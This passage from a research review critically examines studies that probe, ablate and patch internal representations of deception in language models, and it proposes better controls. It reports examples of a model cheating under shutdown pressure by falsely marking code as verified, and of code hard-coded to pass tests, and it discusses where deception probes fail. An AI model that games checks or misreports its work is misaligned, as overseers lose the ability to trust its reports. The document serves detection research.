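Reusing the same small training set in every round can have the opposite effect. The first removal may make the averages nearly equal in the training data but leave a difference in new examples that later probes could not detect. Boxo and colleagues don't say whether they reused examples or how many they trained on. They used 400 arguments per model in a separate analysis of how well the models followed instructions. If they trained the probes on the same arguments, Qwen 14B's 5,120 dimensions outnumbered the examples by more than ten to one.

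With that many dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any labels on its training examples, even random ones. The standard control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, but Boxo and colleagues don't report doing this. On new examples, the shuffled version should score about 50% in every round, and the spread of its scores would show which real scores could be due to chance. With 80 test examples, a useless probe would score between 39% and 61% about 95% of the time. If the shuffled version stayed well above 50% for dozens of rounds, something other than deception would have to explain the count.

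Boxo and colleagues ran the removals partly to check that their probes had learned deception and not a feature that correlates with it. The count can't show this, because if wrong answers tend to produce weaker arguments, a probe for weak arguments could also still work after many rounds of removal.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, used the same removal method on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained probes mainly on DolusChat, a dataset of honest and deceptive replies, and tested them on four parts of a lie-detection benchmark. In one part, the model tries to convince the user of something untrue about itself, such as that it is human. Removal lowered the AUROC there only from 0.84 to 0.82, which they take as a sign that the model partly distributes the signal. But they don't say how many rounds they ran, and a few rounds would do little anyway. On the other three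 parts, the original probe had an AUROC between 0.13 and 0.64, so there was often no useful signal to remove.

### What principal components show

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The main dataset has 1,000 factual questions, each answered once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to give a false answer. Kumar took the hidden state at the last token of each answer, reduced it to its first few principal components, and trained a linear probe on those. The AUROCs were:

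| Components kept | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| Full hidden state | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The probe on the full hidden state, in the last row, separates the two classes almost perfectly. It is linear, so it reads a single direction. This contradicts Kumar's conclusion that deception is multidimensional and that the first row decisively rules out a single direction. The first row shows only that this direction is not the one along which the hidden states vary most.

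For example, suppose the deceptive answers are at (10, 1) and (−10, 1) and the honest ones are at (10, −1) and (−10, −1). The first coordinate, which might represent the topic, varies far more than the second, so it is the first principal component. A probe that uses only this component has an AUROC of 0.5, and adding the second component raises it to 1.0. Deception still has one direction, and the probe needs two components only because topic accounts for more of the variation.

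In the table, five components are enough for an AUROC above 0.9, even though Gemma's hidden states have between 1,152 and 5,376 dimensions. The difference between the two conditions must therefore lie largely along directions in which the hidden states vary a lot. This is compatible with Boxo and colleagues' much larger counts, which come from repeated removal. Removal tests how much is left elsewhere, whereas keeping five components tests whether those five are sufficient. Boxo and colleagues also used different models and labels.

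A linear probe with two labels fits only one direction, so it could not have shown that deception takes more than one. That would need other evidence, such as a nonlinear probe that scored higher. Kumar tried a small neural network, which scored between 0.998 and 1.000, but the linear probe's scores had left no room for improvement.

Kumar also compared each honest answer's hidden state with its deceptive counterpart and looked for principal components of these differences that were larger than chance would produce. Kumar estimated chance by reversing the signs of randomly chosen differences 1,000 times. No component exceeded chance in any model, and Kumar infers that deception consists of many weak features and no coherent subspace.

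As the paper describes it, though, the test could hardly have found anything. Principal components normally measure variation around the average. Suppose the differences along some direction are 3, 4 and 5, a strong and consistent shift. Their variance is 0.67, but reversing the sign of the 5 raises it to 16.2. The real data therefore look less structured than the scrambled data because the shift is consistent. If the analysis doesn't subtract the average, reversing signs changes nothing. In the published results, the first component was between 0.80 and 1.00 times the size needed to pass, as expected if the test cannot succeed.

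### Whether different kinds of deception share a direction

Better evidence against one universal direction comes from testing a probe on a different kind of deception. Kumar had two further datasets, one of role-playing scenarios in which a character deceives someone and one in which the model's answer contradicts its apparent belief. For Gemma 3 27B, the AUROCs were:

| Trained on | Instructed lies | Role play | Contradicted beliefs |
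|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe worked perfectly on its own kind of data, and most failed on the others. Retraining the probes at the best layer for the new dataset didn't help on average. A probe with an AUROC of 0.15 on another dataset still separates its classes, but with the opposite sign.

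Moustafa and colleagues found the same reversal. In one part of their benchmark, the model falsely denies knowing how to do something hazardous. Most of their probes scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on this part. They infer that the model represents false denials under safety pressure in the opposite way to direct fabrications. A simpler possibility is that the probes partly detect tone. If fabrications in the training data sound more helpful than honest answers, while false denials sound like refusals, a probe for tone would get every comparison backwards.

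Failed transfer therefore has two possible explanations. The model may have a separate direction for each kind of deception, or it may have a shared one that the probes overlook because cues specific to the training data are easier to use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found evidence for something shared in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on Apollo Research's role-playing data and tested them on its insider-trading and sandbagging data. They used the first 100 principal components of the training data and looked for a subset on which a probe would transfer well:

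| What the probe could use | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Best components found by search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| 100 components, trained on the test domain | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The search added whichever component most improved the score in the new domain and stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. Although the probe learned its weights only from role play, it scored close to a probe trained on the new domain. The search used labels from the new domain, so Yoo and Skapars treat its scores as an upper limit. To avoid using these labels, they had a language model read the examples at either end of each component and judge whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. This method recovered 78% of the possible gain for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging.

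The final probe still reads one direction, so the 8 to 15 components are not a count of deception directions either. Restricting the probe's inputs mainly stops it from relying on cues that fail elsewhere. On these two tests, selecting the same number of components by variance or by their weight in the original probe did much worse, and selecting by weight was no better than using the full hidden state. A ranking based on one deception dataset can therefore pick the wrong components for another. These results come from one layer of one model and one training dataset.

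The type of lie in the training data also matters. DolusChat contains fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and Moustafa and colleagues trained a separate probe on each. At two thirds of the model's depth, training on fabrications worked best for lies about the model's identity, and omissions worked best for both tests that put the model in a harmful context. For a test in which the model hides the user's gender, leaving out DolusChat worked best. Combining all three types never gave the highest score. Moustafa and colleagues didn't test whether these differences were larger than chance would produce, so the exact order may be due to chance. But their results give little support to the idea that any sample of lies would reveal the same single direction.

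They also checked whether a sparse autoencoder would isolate deception more cleanly. Logistic probes on 131,072 sparse features of Gemma-2-27B did no better than probes on the original hidden states. Both scored 0.67 on the identity test and near or below chance on the other three. Because the probes could use every feature, the result doesn't show whether a handful would have been enough.

### How the direction changes between layers

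The number of directions also depends on how many layers one looks at. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) followed 17 concepts, including deception, through 29 models without chat training. For each concept, Henry ran about 250 pairs of passages through the models, with one passage in each pair expressing the concept and the other meant not to. At each layer, Henry took the direction between the average activations of the two classes. Henry then divided the layers into regions around the points where the classes were furthest apart, averaging 2.2 regions per concept.

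Within a region, the direction changed substantially: the cosine between the directions at the first and last layers averaged 0.285. Estimation error can't easily explain this, because directions estimated from two separate halves of the data at the same layer had a cosine of about 0.97 in most of the models Henry checked, though the error is probably larger at the start of a region, where the classes are closer together. Adding up the directions found at different layers could therefore make one changing direction look like several.

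Henry also removed each concept's direction while the models ran. This reduced the separation between the classes at the final layer by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. The average covers all 17 concepts and leaves out 21 cases in which removal did not reduce the separation, almost all of them in two GPT-2 models. The concept's direction therefore matters far more than a random one, but it does not necessarily hold two thirds of the information.

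Separation can fall while a probe's AUROC stays the same because Henry measures separation as the distance between the class averages divided by the spread of the hidden states in all directions together. Suppose the averages are 2 apart along an axis with no noise, and the spread along another axis is 10. The separation is 0.2, although a probe can tell the classes apart perfectly. If an edit brings the averages to 0.67 apart, the separation falls by two thirds, but the probe's AUROC remains 1.0.

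Something similar happened in real models. In the two Gemma-2 models, removal reduced the separation by 38.6% on average. But in the smaller one, Gemma-2-2B, a probe still had an AUROC of about 0.95 on new examples after the removal. In GPT-2, the same kind of removal lowered the AUROC from 0.995 to 0.64.

Henry attributes the Gemma result to how widely these models spread the contrast between paired passages. The participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², measures this spread, where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal axis. It equals 10 when the variance is split equally among ten axes and is about 1 when nearly all of it lies along one. The ratio was 20 to 78 in Gemma-2 and 3 to 14 in other families. With a wide spread, 250 pairs are too few to estimate the direction reliably. Henry projects that deception and three other slow concepts would each need roughly 1,300 to 1,500 pairs in Gemma-2-2B.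 A researcher with a few hundred examples could easily remove the wrong direction and conclude that many directions carry deception.

In a comparison across six models, deception was also one of four concepts for which the direction between averages made the worst probe. For the other three, logistic regression scored at least as well as it did on the average concept, so the models held the information and the simpler method missed it. Henry treats deception as a separate case. The data may be one reason, since human raters accepted only about 63% of the deception pairs, because the second passage often expressed honesty rather than merely lacking deception. The models were also reading passages about deception, not deceiving anyone, so the direction may have little to do with lies the models tell.

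### What the labels measure

A count of deception directions is only as meaningful as the labels used to find them, and Kumar's data show that a probe can learn to detect the instruction to lie instead of the lie itself. In 29% to 41% of the answers labeled deceptive, the model answered correctly despite the instruction. The probe separated these failed lies from honest answers about as well as it separated successful lies from honest answers, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 respectively for Gemma 3 27B. Kumar acknowledges that the probe detects the deceptive prompt, not whether the model deceives.

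Some of the labels for successful lies are wrong too. Kumar counted an answer as a lie if it did not contain the exact text of the correct answer. One response that said *South Pacific* takes place during World War II was labeled a lie because the answer key had "WWII". Such errors matter more for training a probe on successful lies alone than for the near-perfect scores, which barely depend on these labels.

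The probe's main clue is more likely to be the instruction to lie than the words of the answers. All four models reached AUROCs above 0.98 within the first fifth of their layers, which is easier to explain by different instructions than by a plan to deceive. Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one, but information about the instruction can remain in the residual stream after that. For a classifier that used only word frequencies, Kumar reports an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.56, far below the probe's. Uncertainty about the next word is also a less likely explanation. When Kumar removed the part of the hidden states that correlates with it, the AUROC fell by at most 0.004.

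The probes were also sensitive to style. Kumar told the models to answer honestly or lie in styles such as a pirate, a small child or a robot. The probes' average AUROC fell to 0.76 for the 4B model and 0.49 for the 27B model. Probes trained on four of the eight styles averaged 0.98 on the other four in both models. Kumar concludes that the failure came from narrow training data.

That explains only part of the improvement in the 27B model. The second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at layer 34 even the probe trained without extra styles scored 0.92 on the four new ones. Most of the recovery from 0.49 to 0.98 therefore didn't require training on additional styles. A probe that works across styles may also just recognise the instruction more robustly, as Kumar points out.

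Labelling by truth avoids the instruction problem but misses deception that involves no falsehood. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the example of a question about which industry the chipmaker Broadcom works in. Replying that it "originally manufactured LEDs" is misleading but not false. Berger trained linear probes to recognise false statements from the outputs of ten attention heads, then tested them on 97 questions with three possible answers each. For half of the probes, a question preceded each statement in both training and testing. The shares of answers that the probes classified as deceptive were:

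| Model and training | Lies | Misleading but not false | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, statements alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with questions | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, statements alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B, with questions | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, statements alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B, with questions | 65% | 82% | 19% |

Probes trained on statements alone missed about half of the misleading answers. Adding the questions helped, and Berger suggests that false statements are easier to recognise as deceptive within a dialogue. But many of the misleading answers also avoid the question. The probes could be detecting replies that don't fit the question, which would explain why Mistral's probes flagged misleading answers more often than outright lies. Adding irrelevant but harmless answers would test this.

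Even then, the labels would not show intent. Berger had the models process prepared answers for the probe tests, so none was trying to mislead anyone. Boxo and colleagues' label has a related weakness, because their prompt allowed the model to put persuasiveness ahead of accuracy, and a small model might defend a wrong answer without knowing it was wrong. They accept that this may not be true deception. Berger proposes looking for representations of what the model expects its listener to believe, which is closer to what distinguishes deception from error.

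Yoo and Skapars had GPT-4o label each response as honest, ambiguous or deceptive, and they discarded the ambiguous ones. This method allows for misleading statements, but it makes the result depend on GPT-4o's judgement and removes the cases in which intent is hardest to determine. None of these labels is right for every purpose. The directions that encode an instruction, a falsehood and an intention to mislead could all differ, so a study that mixes them could find several "deception directions" even if each had only one.

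### The missing test of the norm

None of these studies randomised the norm of the hidden states or trained a probe on the norm alone, and we know of no other study that has tried norm ablation on deception. Good results from linear probes don't rule out information in the norm, since the norm and the orientation can carry the same information.

A useful test could start from Long and colleagues' true-or-false format. All answers are then one word long, and the researcher can take the hidden state just before the answer. The test could proceed as follows:

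1. Select statements that the model judges correctly under an honest instruction, so that a wrong answer under a deceptive one is more likely to be a lie than a mistake.
2. Write many versions of both instructions with the same number of tokens and similarly common words. Combine each with several styles.
3. Within the deceptive instructions, compare the cases in which the model lied with those in which it told the truth anyway. The instruction is the same in both groups, so its wording cannot separate them.
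4. Balance the groups for true and false statements, topic and difficulty. Otherwise "lied" could simply mean that the statement was easy.
5. Train separate probes on the original vectors, the vectors rescaled to length 1, and the norm with its square. Adding norm and dimension randomisation would make the results comparable with those for BERT.
6. Train another probe on prompt length, word frequency and the model's confidence in its answer, then see whether adding the norm improves it.
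7. Test every probe on statements, instructions and styles that were absent from training.

If the norms of the two groups differ, recalculating them with the outlier dimensions set to their averages would show whether the difference remains. Measuring the norms from the average hidden state as well as from zero would show whether the difference depends on the choice of origin.

The test would also need more data than most deception studies have used. With 200 lies and 200 truthful answers in the test set, the AUROC of a probe that performs at chance has a standard error of about 0.029. BERT's result for swapped words, 0.556 after dimension randomisation, would be less than two standard errors above chance. With 1,000 of each, the standard error falls to 0.013, and the same result would be more than four standard errors above chance.

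## Whether removing the deception signal changes behaviour

A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the part of the hidden state it reads also produces deception. Several experiments have tested this by editing a model's internal values while it runs and checking whether it still lies.

### How an instruction to lie changes hidden states

The most detailed experiment of this kind builds on Long and colleagues' true-or-false task, which uses truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts. They report that their probes predicted the coming answer most accurately near layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B, about halfway through each model. The peak depends on the data and the probe, and in their detailed tables the best layers for one type of probe range from 15 to 17 in Llama and from 24 to 26 in Gemma.

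Long and colleagues infer that the model keeps the facts intact and that later layers switch the answer. Probes trained separately for each prompt can't establish this. A model that always lies answers "False" exactly when the statement is true, so a probe trained to predict the truth could be detecting the model's upcoming answer and reversing it.

They also compared average sparse-autoencoder features between prompts. In Llama, the features under the truthful and deceptive prompts became much less similar between layers 10 and 16, while those under the truthful and neutral prompts kept a cosine similarity above 0.95. A few features were active almost only under one prompt, such as one at layer 16 under the truthful prompt and one at layer 32 under the deceptive prompt.

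Long and colleagues suggest that such features suppress the truth in the middle layers and strengthen the lie in the late ones. But they selected the features whose activity differed most between the two prompts, so the features may only be responding to the wording. They acknowledge that they didn't intervene on the model, so they didn't test whether the features affect the answer.

### Splitting a truth probe into features

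Tiwari and colleagues added the interventions, working at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B with 1,600 statements, all under the deceptive prompt. Their probe is a direction w that separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, even though the model is prompted to lie. The probe therefore detects whether a statement is true, not whether the model is lying about it.

The experiment had five steps:

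1. Split the probe. If a sparse autoencoder's features have directions dᵢ and strengths fᵢ, the probe's score w·h is approximately Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ). Rank the features by the size of w·dᵢ, their alignment with the probe.
2. Rank the same features by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The measure is the average size of ∂M/∂fᵢ, where M is the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False".
3. Form three groups of equal size: "shared" features near the top of both rankings, "probe-only" features near the top of the alignment ranking alone, and random features.
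4. Subtract one group's contribution, Σ fᵢdᵢ, from the hidden state and let the later layers run.
5. Record how often the answer switches between "True" and "False", and how much the probe's score changes.

The two rankings had little in common, but they overlapped more than chance would predict. They shared 2 of their top 16 features (0.02 expected by chance) and 22 of their top 200 (2.4 expected).

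Tiwari and colleagues also tried a selection that takes account of how active each feature is. They trained a set of weights to reproduce the probe's score from as few features as possible, and removed the 16 features with the largest weights. The averages over five runs were:

| Removed at layer 20 | Answers switched | Relative change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | – |
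| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 features the answer is most sensitive to | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the shared features switched twice as many answers as removing the most aligned ones, while changing the probe's score much less. The size of the edit doesn't explain this, because removing the shared features took away only 5.7% of the hidden state's norm, compared with 13.9% for the most aligned features. The gap was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and removed them on the other half. In that test, removing shared features switched 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features switched 8.5%.

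### How far the probe and the behaviour come apart

The paper's title, *Decodability is Not Causality*, overstates these results. Removing the probe's direction switched 18.1% of answers, so the direction did affect behaviour. Removing the 16 features that contribute most to the probe's score had almost the same effect, and also changed that score the most.

The most aligned features did poorly because the alignment ranking ignores whether a feature is active. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the probe's score, but one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 5 adds 1.5. Tiwari and colleagues accept this and limit their conclusion to rankings based on the probe's weights alone.

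Those weights can also be unstable. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic probes with different penalties on large weights, and all the probes classified the training data with 98% to 100% accuracy. Yet the top 30 features of the most heavily penalised probe overlapped with those of the unpenalised probe by only 7%. Researchers who used different penalties could therefore identify almost entirely different "truth features" from the same hidden states.

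Removing 16 random features is a weak control because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given input, so removing them barely changes the hidden state. As with outlier dimensions, a fairer control would make an equally large edit in a random direction. Removing the most aligned features partly makes up for this, since it made a larger edit but switched fewer answers.

The answers also show that removing the signal didn't make the model honest. Gemma answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements, so it was mostly repeating one answer rather than reversing the truth. If half the statements were true, its overall accuracy of 40.3% implies it lied about nearly all the false statements but only about a fifth of the true ones.

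Removing the shared features made the model lie slightly more. The edit changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell to 33.0%, which means about 70 of those 86 changes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Tiwari and colleagues explain that the features carry evidence that a statement is true, so removing them pushes the model towards "False". This would make sense for an honest model, but a model that was using this evidence to lie would answer "False" because the statement looked true, so removing the evidence should push it towards "True". The features may instead promote the word "True". Asking the model to answer "A" or "B", with the meanings of the letters swapped in half the prompts, would test this.

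A second probe, which detects code that Qwen3-8B hard-coded to pass visible tests, shows another way the method can fail. The sparse autoencoder preserved only 26% of the difference in score between such code and correct code. Removing 50 features changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the hidden states the autoencoder rebuilt, but only 2.1% on the real ones. If removing features has no effect on a model, the autoencoder may have missed the signal.

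### Forty-six attention heads in Llama 2

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) made an early case that lying is localized in a specific part of the model. They studied Llama-2-70b-chat, which has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. To make sure that wrong answers were lies and not mistakes, they used statements that a smaller Llama model had judged correctly with over 85% confidence. With the best prompts, the large model lied much more consistently than Gemma. It was right more than 95% of the time when told to be honest and less than 5% of the time when told to lie.

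Campbell and colleagues first trained a probe on each head's output under the honest prompt, then tested it under the lying prompt without retraining. Before about layer 23, many probes still identified true statements, some with about 90% accuracy. In later layers, accuracy fell as low as 10%, which means those probes labelled most statements incorrectly. The researchers suggest that the model estimates the truth and then negates it around layers 19 to 23. The later heads could also represent the answer the model is about to give, which is false when it lies. Campbell and colleagues leave open whether the signal represents truth, intent or the answer.

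Next they used activation patching, which replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another. They inserted attention outputs from honest runs into lying runs at the last 25 tokens, five layers at a time. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%.

To narrow this down, they left out one head at a time from the patch on 50 scientific statements. Leaving out a head made a difference for only 46 of the 320 heads in these layers. They then patched those 46 in both directions, with the following accuracies:

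| Topic | Honest prompt | Lying prompt | Lying prompt, honest heads | Honest prompt, lying heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% | 19.5% |
| Cities | 83.9% | 4.5% | 68.8% | 48.2% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 72.1% | 9.3% |
| Animals | 89.9% | 5.1% | 63.5% | 13.1% |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% | 35.4% |
| Chemical elements | 64.8% | 15.1% | 46.0% | 40.0% |

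A patch that only scrambled the answer would bring accuracy to about 50%. The results for facts, companies and animals are therefore good evidence that the heads can make a lying model answer correctly, but partial scrambling could explain the results for inventions and elements. With another pair of prompts, patching honest heads into the lying model brought its accuracy to at least 89% on every topic, while the reverse patch had a weaker effect and left the honest model's accuracy between 33% and 79%.

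The patch also covers 25 tokens, so the site is larger than the count of 46 heads suggests. On scientific facts, patching the heads at only the last token raised accuracy from 4.4% to 8.8%. Patching the last five tokens raised it to 35.2%, and patching the last fifteen raised it to 70.4%. A study of only the last token's hidden state would have missed most of the effect.

The abstract of the workshop version of *Localizing Lying in Llama* cites concept erasure as a third independent method that finds the same five layers, but the agreement is only partial. Campbell and colleagues used a variant of LEACE to remove linear information about truth from the last 15 tokens. Accuracy changed most when they did this at layers 19 to 23, but also at layers 25 to 29.

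### What a successful patch shows

A successful patch shows that changing a site is sufficient to change the output. The same information may also be stored elsewhere. Suppose two sites, A and B, each hold +1 in an honest run and −1 in a lying run, and the model answers honestly if their sum is at least 0:

| Run | A | B | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 | 2 | Honest |
| Lying | −1 | −1 | −2 | Lie |
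| Lying, A patched from the honest run | 1 | −1 | 0 | Honest |
| Lying, B patched from the honest run | −1 | 1 | 0 | Honest |
| Lying, A set to zero | 0 | −1 | −1 | Lie |
| Honest, A patched from the lying run | −1 | 1 | 0 | Honest |

A researcher who patched only site A would conclude that it controls lying, although site B is just as important. Two other experiments would reveal the mistake, because setting A to zero doesn't stop the lie and patching A from the lying run doesn't produce one. With Campbell and colleagues' main prompt, patching the 46 heads from the lying run does produce lies on most topics. The effect is weaker with other prompts, which suggests that something outside those heads can keep the model honest.

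If the honest and lying runs used the same statement, as the description implies, the patched heads may also have carried the answer itself rather than a decision to be honest. Patching between different statements would distinguish the two, for example from an honest run on a true statement into a lying run on a false one. The model should then answer "False", which is correct for its own statement, if the heads carry honesty, and "True" if they carry the answer.

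Long and colleagues didn't test the claim directly, because they studied smaller models and did no patching. The largest changes they found were about halfway through the network, whereas layers 19 to 23 are only about a quarter of the way through Llama-2-70b. The layers may not correspond across models, or the two studies may have detected different steps of the process.

### Removing features and retraining the model

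If deception had a local site, one might expect to delete it for good. Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tested this on DistilGPT-2, a model with 82 million parameters, using 1,000 truthful and 1,000 deceptive statements written by GPT-4. Each of ten cycles went as follows:

1. Score each sparse-autoencoder feature in two MLP layers for deception.
2. Remove up to 50 of the highest-scoring features, stopping before perplexity rises too much.
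3. Train the model for five epochs on the deceptive statements only.
4. Measure the deception score and the perplexity on Wikipedia text again.

The deception score dropped after each removal and recovered during training, often rising above its previous value. Over the ten cycles, perplexity rose from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is distributed and entangled with the model's general language ability.

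The recovery is weak evidence for this because training on deceptive text teaches the model whatever the removal took away. Even if deception had depended on a single feature, deleting it and then training on 1,000 deceptive statements could create a new feature that does the same job, and the score would recover just as it did here. As with a retrained probe, the recovery shows that the system can learn the concept after the removal, which doesn't establish how it stored the concept before.

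The score has its own problem, since it doesn't measure whether the model deceives anyone. It is calculated for each feature as

score = (maximum activation on deceptive text) / (mean activation on truthful text + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This formula favours features that are rarely active, whether or not they have anything to do with deception. Suppose a feature has strength 5 on one text in every hundred, truthful or deceptive, and 0 on the rest. Its score is 5/0.05 = 100. Another feature has strength 5 on every deceptive text and 1 on every truthful one, so it separates them perfectly, but its score is only 5.

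The drop after each removal is also nearly automatic, because the calculation sets the activations of removed features to zero. Kapelko found that even a few epochs of training changed the model so much that the old feature dictionary was no longer valid. Some of the recovery could therefore come from measuring the retrained model with features that no longer fit it.

The rise in perplexity is equally hard to interpret. Perplexity rose mainly during training, and fifty epochs on the same 1,000 statements would probably make a small model worse at predicting Wikipedia text even with no features removed. Kapelko acknowledges that the study lacks a control in which random features are removed. A full comparison would remove either high-scoring or random features, train on either deceptive or neutral text, and count false answers to direct questions. Deception may well be distributed in DistilGPT-2,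 but this experiment would probably have given similar results if it weren't.

### When removing and adding a feature have the same effect

Some edits change deceptive behaviour without changing the concept the researcher had in mind. *Emotion steering moves cheat* (2026) describes an example in which Gemma-2-2B plays a coding assistant that has failed seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again. It can solve the task honestly or cheat by setting a variable that falsely marks its solution as verified.

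The experiment used a sparse-autoencoder feature that helps predict cheating. Holding the feature at zero raised the rate of cheating by about 25 percentage points, and so did holding it at a high value. If the feature simply promoted or restrained cheating, the two edits should have had opposite effects. According to the write-up, both edits disrupted the model's deliberation, perhaps because they produced hidden states unlike any it normally has. Making the same edits to unrelated features would show how much of the increase comes from disruption alone.

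This evidence is weak because it comes from an unreviewed post about one small model, which the forum LessWrong rejected automatically, and because language models judged whether each response was cheating. In another experiment from the same post, two judges put the cheating rate for the same responses at 80% and 33%. The test is still worth copying because it takes few resources and can expose an effect that removal alone would hide.

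The post also describes subtracting a probe's direction for cheating from the hidden states. This didn't consistently reduce cheating, but each comparison was uncertain by about 20 to 25 points. By contrast, subtracting a direction derived from stories about authorised and unauthorised actions lowered the cheating rate in one scenario from 65% to 20%, and adding it raised the rate from 65% to 72%. This is closer to what one would expect from a direction that affects the behaviour, although the increase was small.

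### A direction that works without being used

Researchers can also search for a direction by training it until patching along it changes the model's output in the desired way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can produce a direction the model doesn't normally use.

Patching along a direction v of length 1 changes only that component of the hidden state:

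h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h)v,

where h_source comes from the other run. Makelov and colleagues' example is a tiny network that turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The coordinate h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The coordinate h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. Only h₃ carries the input through.

An input of 5 gives the state (5, 0, 5), and an input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1). Patching from the first into the second along (1, 1, 0)/√2 turns the second into (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had changed to 5, although h₃ is still 1. This happens because the patch direction includes both h₁ and h₂, so the difference in h₁ activates h₂.

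Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. They patched information about the order of the names and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average. They then repeated the patch without the part of the direction that has no effect on the component's output:

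| Patched | Preference lost | Without the disconnected part |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | – |
| Trained direction in that MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer had a far larger effect than patching the entire layer. The layer has 3,072 internal coordinates and only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on its output. With so many of these directions, the kind of combination seen in the tiny network could easily occur here too. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, which suggests that the model does use it.

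Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that inputs naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, so even a faithful direction will often have a disconnected part. To show this, they apply the test to h₃ in the tiny network. The connected part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with it changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so by this standard h₃ would also be an illusion, even though it is the one coordinate that determines the output.

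That result depends on leaving the connected part at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, changes the output to 5, and h₃ passes the test. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the result worse. But (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, because a network with one output has only one connected direction. The tiny network therefore illustrates the problem well but can't show whether the test detects it.

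Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a component matters if patching it removes half the model's preference, even if the answer stays the same. This is also a reason for deception studies to report changes in logits as well as switched answers.

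Makelov and colleagues' warning about locating concepts holds whatever the effect is called. The result for the whole MLP layer doesn't depend on the disputed test, and it provides no evidence that the layer normally passes on the order of the names. The layer could contain two signals that always cancel, but Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible because similar directions should exist in many MLP layers. A researcher who trained a direction to make a lying model honest could find one in a layer that plays no part in lying.

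### Results that would support a causal site

No single intervention can establish that a site produces deception, but several together could make a strong case:

| Experiment | Expected result at a causal site | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Patch honest values into lying runs, and lying values into honest runs | Both patches change most answers | Another site can keep the original behaviour going |
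| Patch from a run on a different statement | The model is honest about its own statement | The site carries the answer, not the choice to lie |
| Replace the site's values with their average | The model lies less | Other copies exist, or later layers compensate |
| Raise and lower the site's value | Deception changes in opposite directions | The edit disrupts the model generally |
| Make an equally large edit elsewhere | Deception changes much less | Any large edit has this effect |
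| Patch the whole component as well as one direction | Both patches change the answer | The direction activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use |
| Change the answer words and the wording of the instruction | The effect remains | The site responds to particular words |

Ablating the site should also leave unrelated tasks of similar difficulty intact, and the effect should hold on statements that the researcher didn't use to choose the site. To support a claim about deception in general, the effect would have to extend to cases where nobody told the model to lie.

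The 46 heads in Llama-2-70b come closest, since patching them works in both directions for some prompts and topics. Patching them between different statements would be a good next experiment, because it needs no new method and would show whether the heads carry a decision to lie or only the word "True" or "False".
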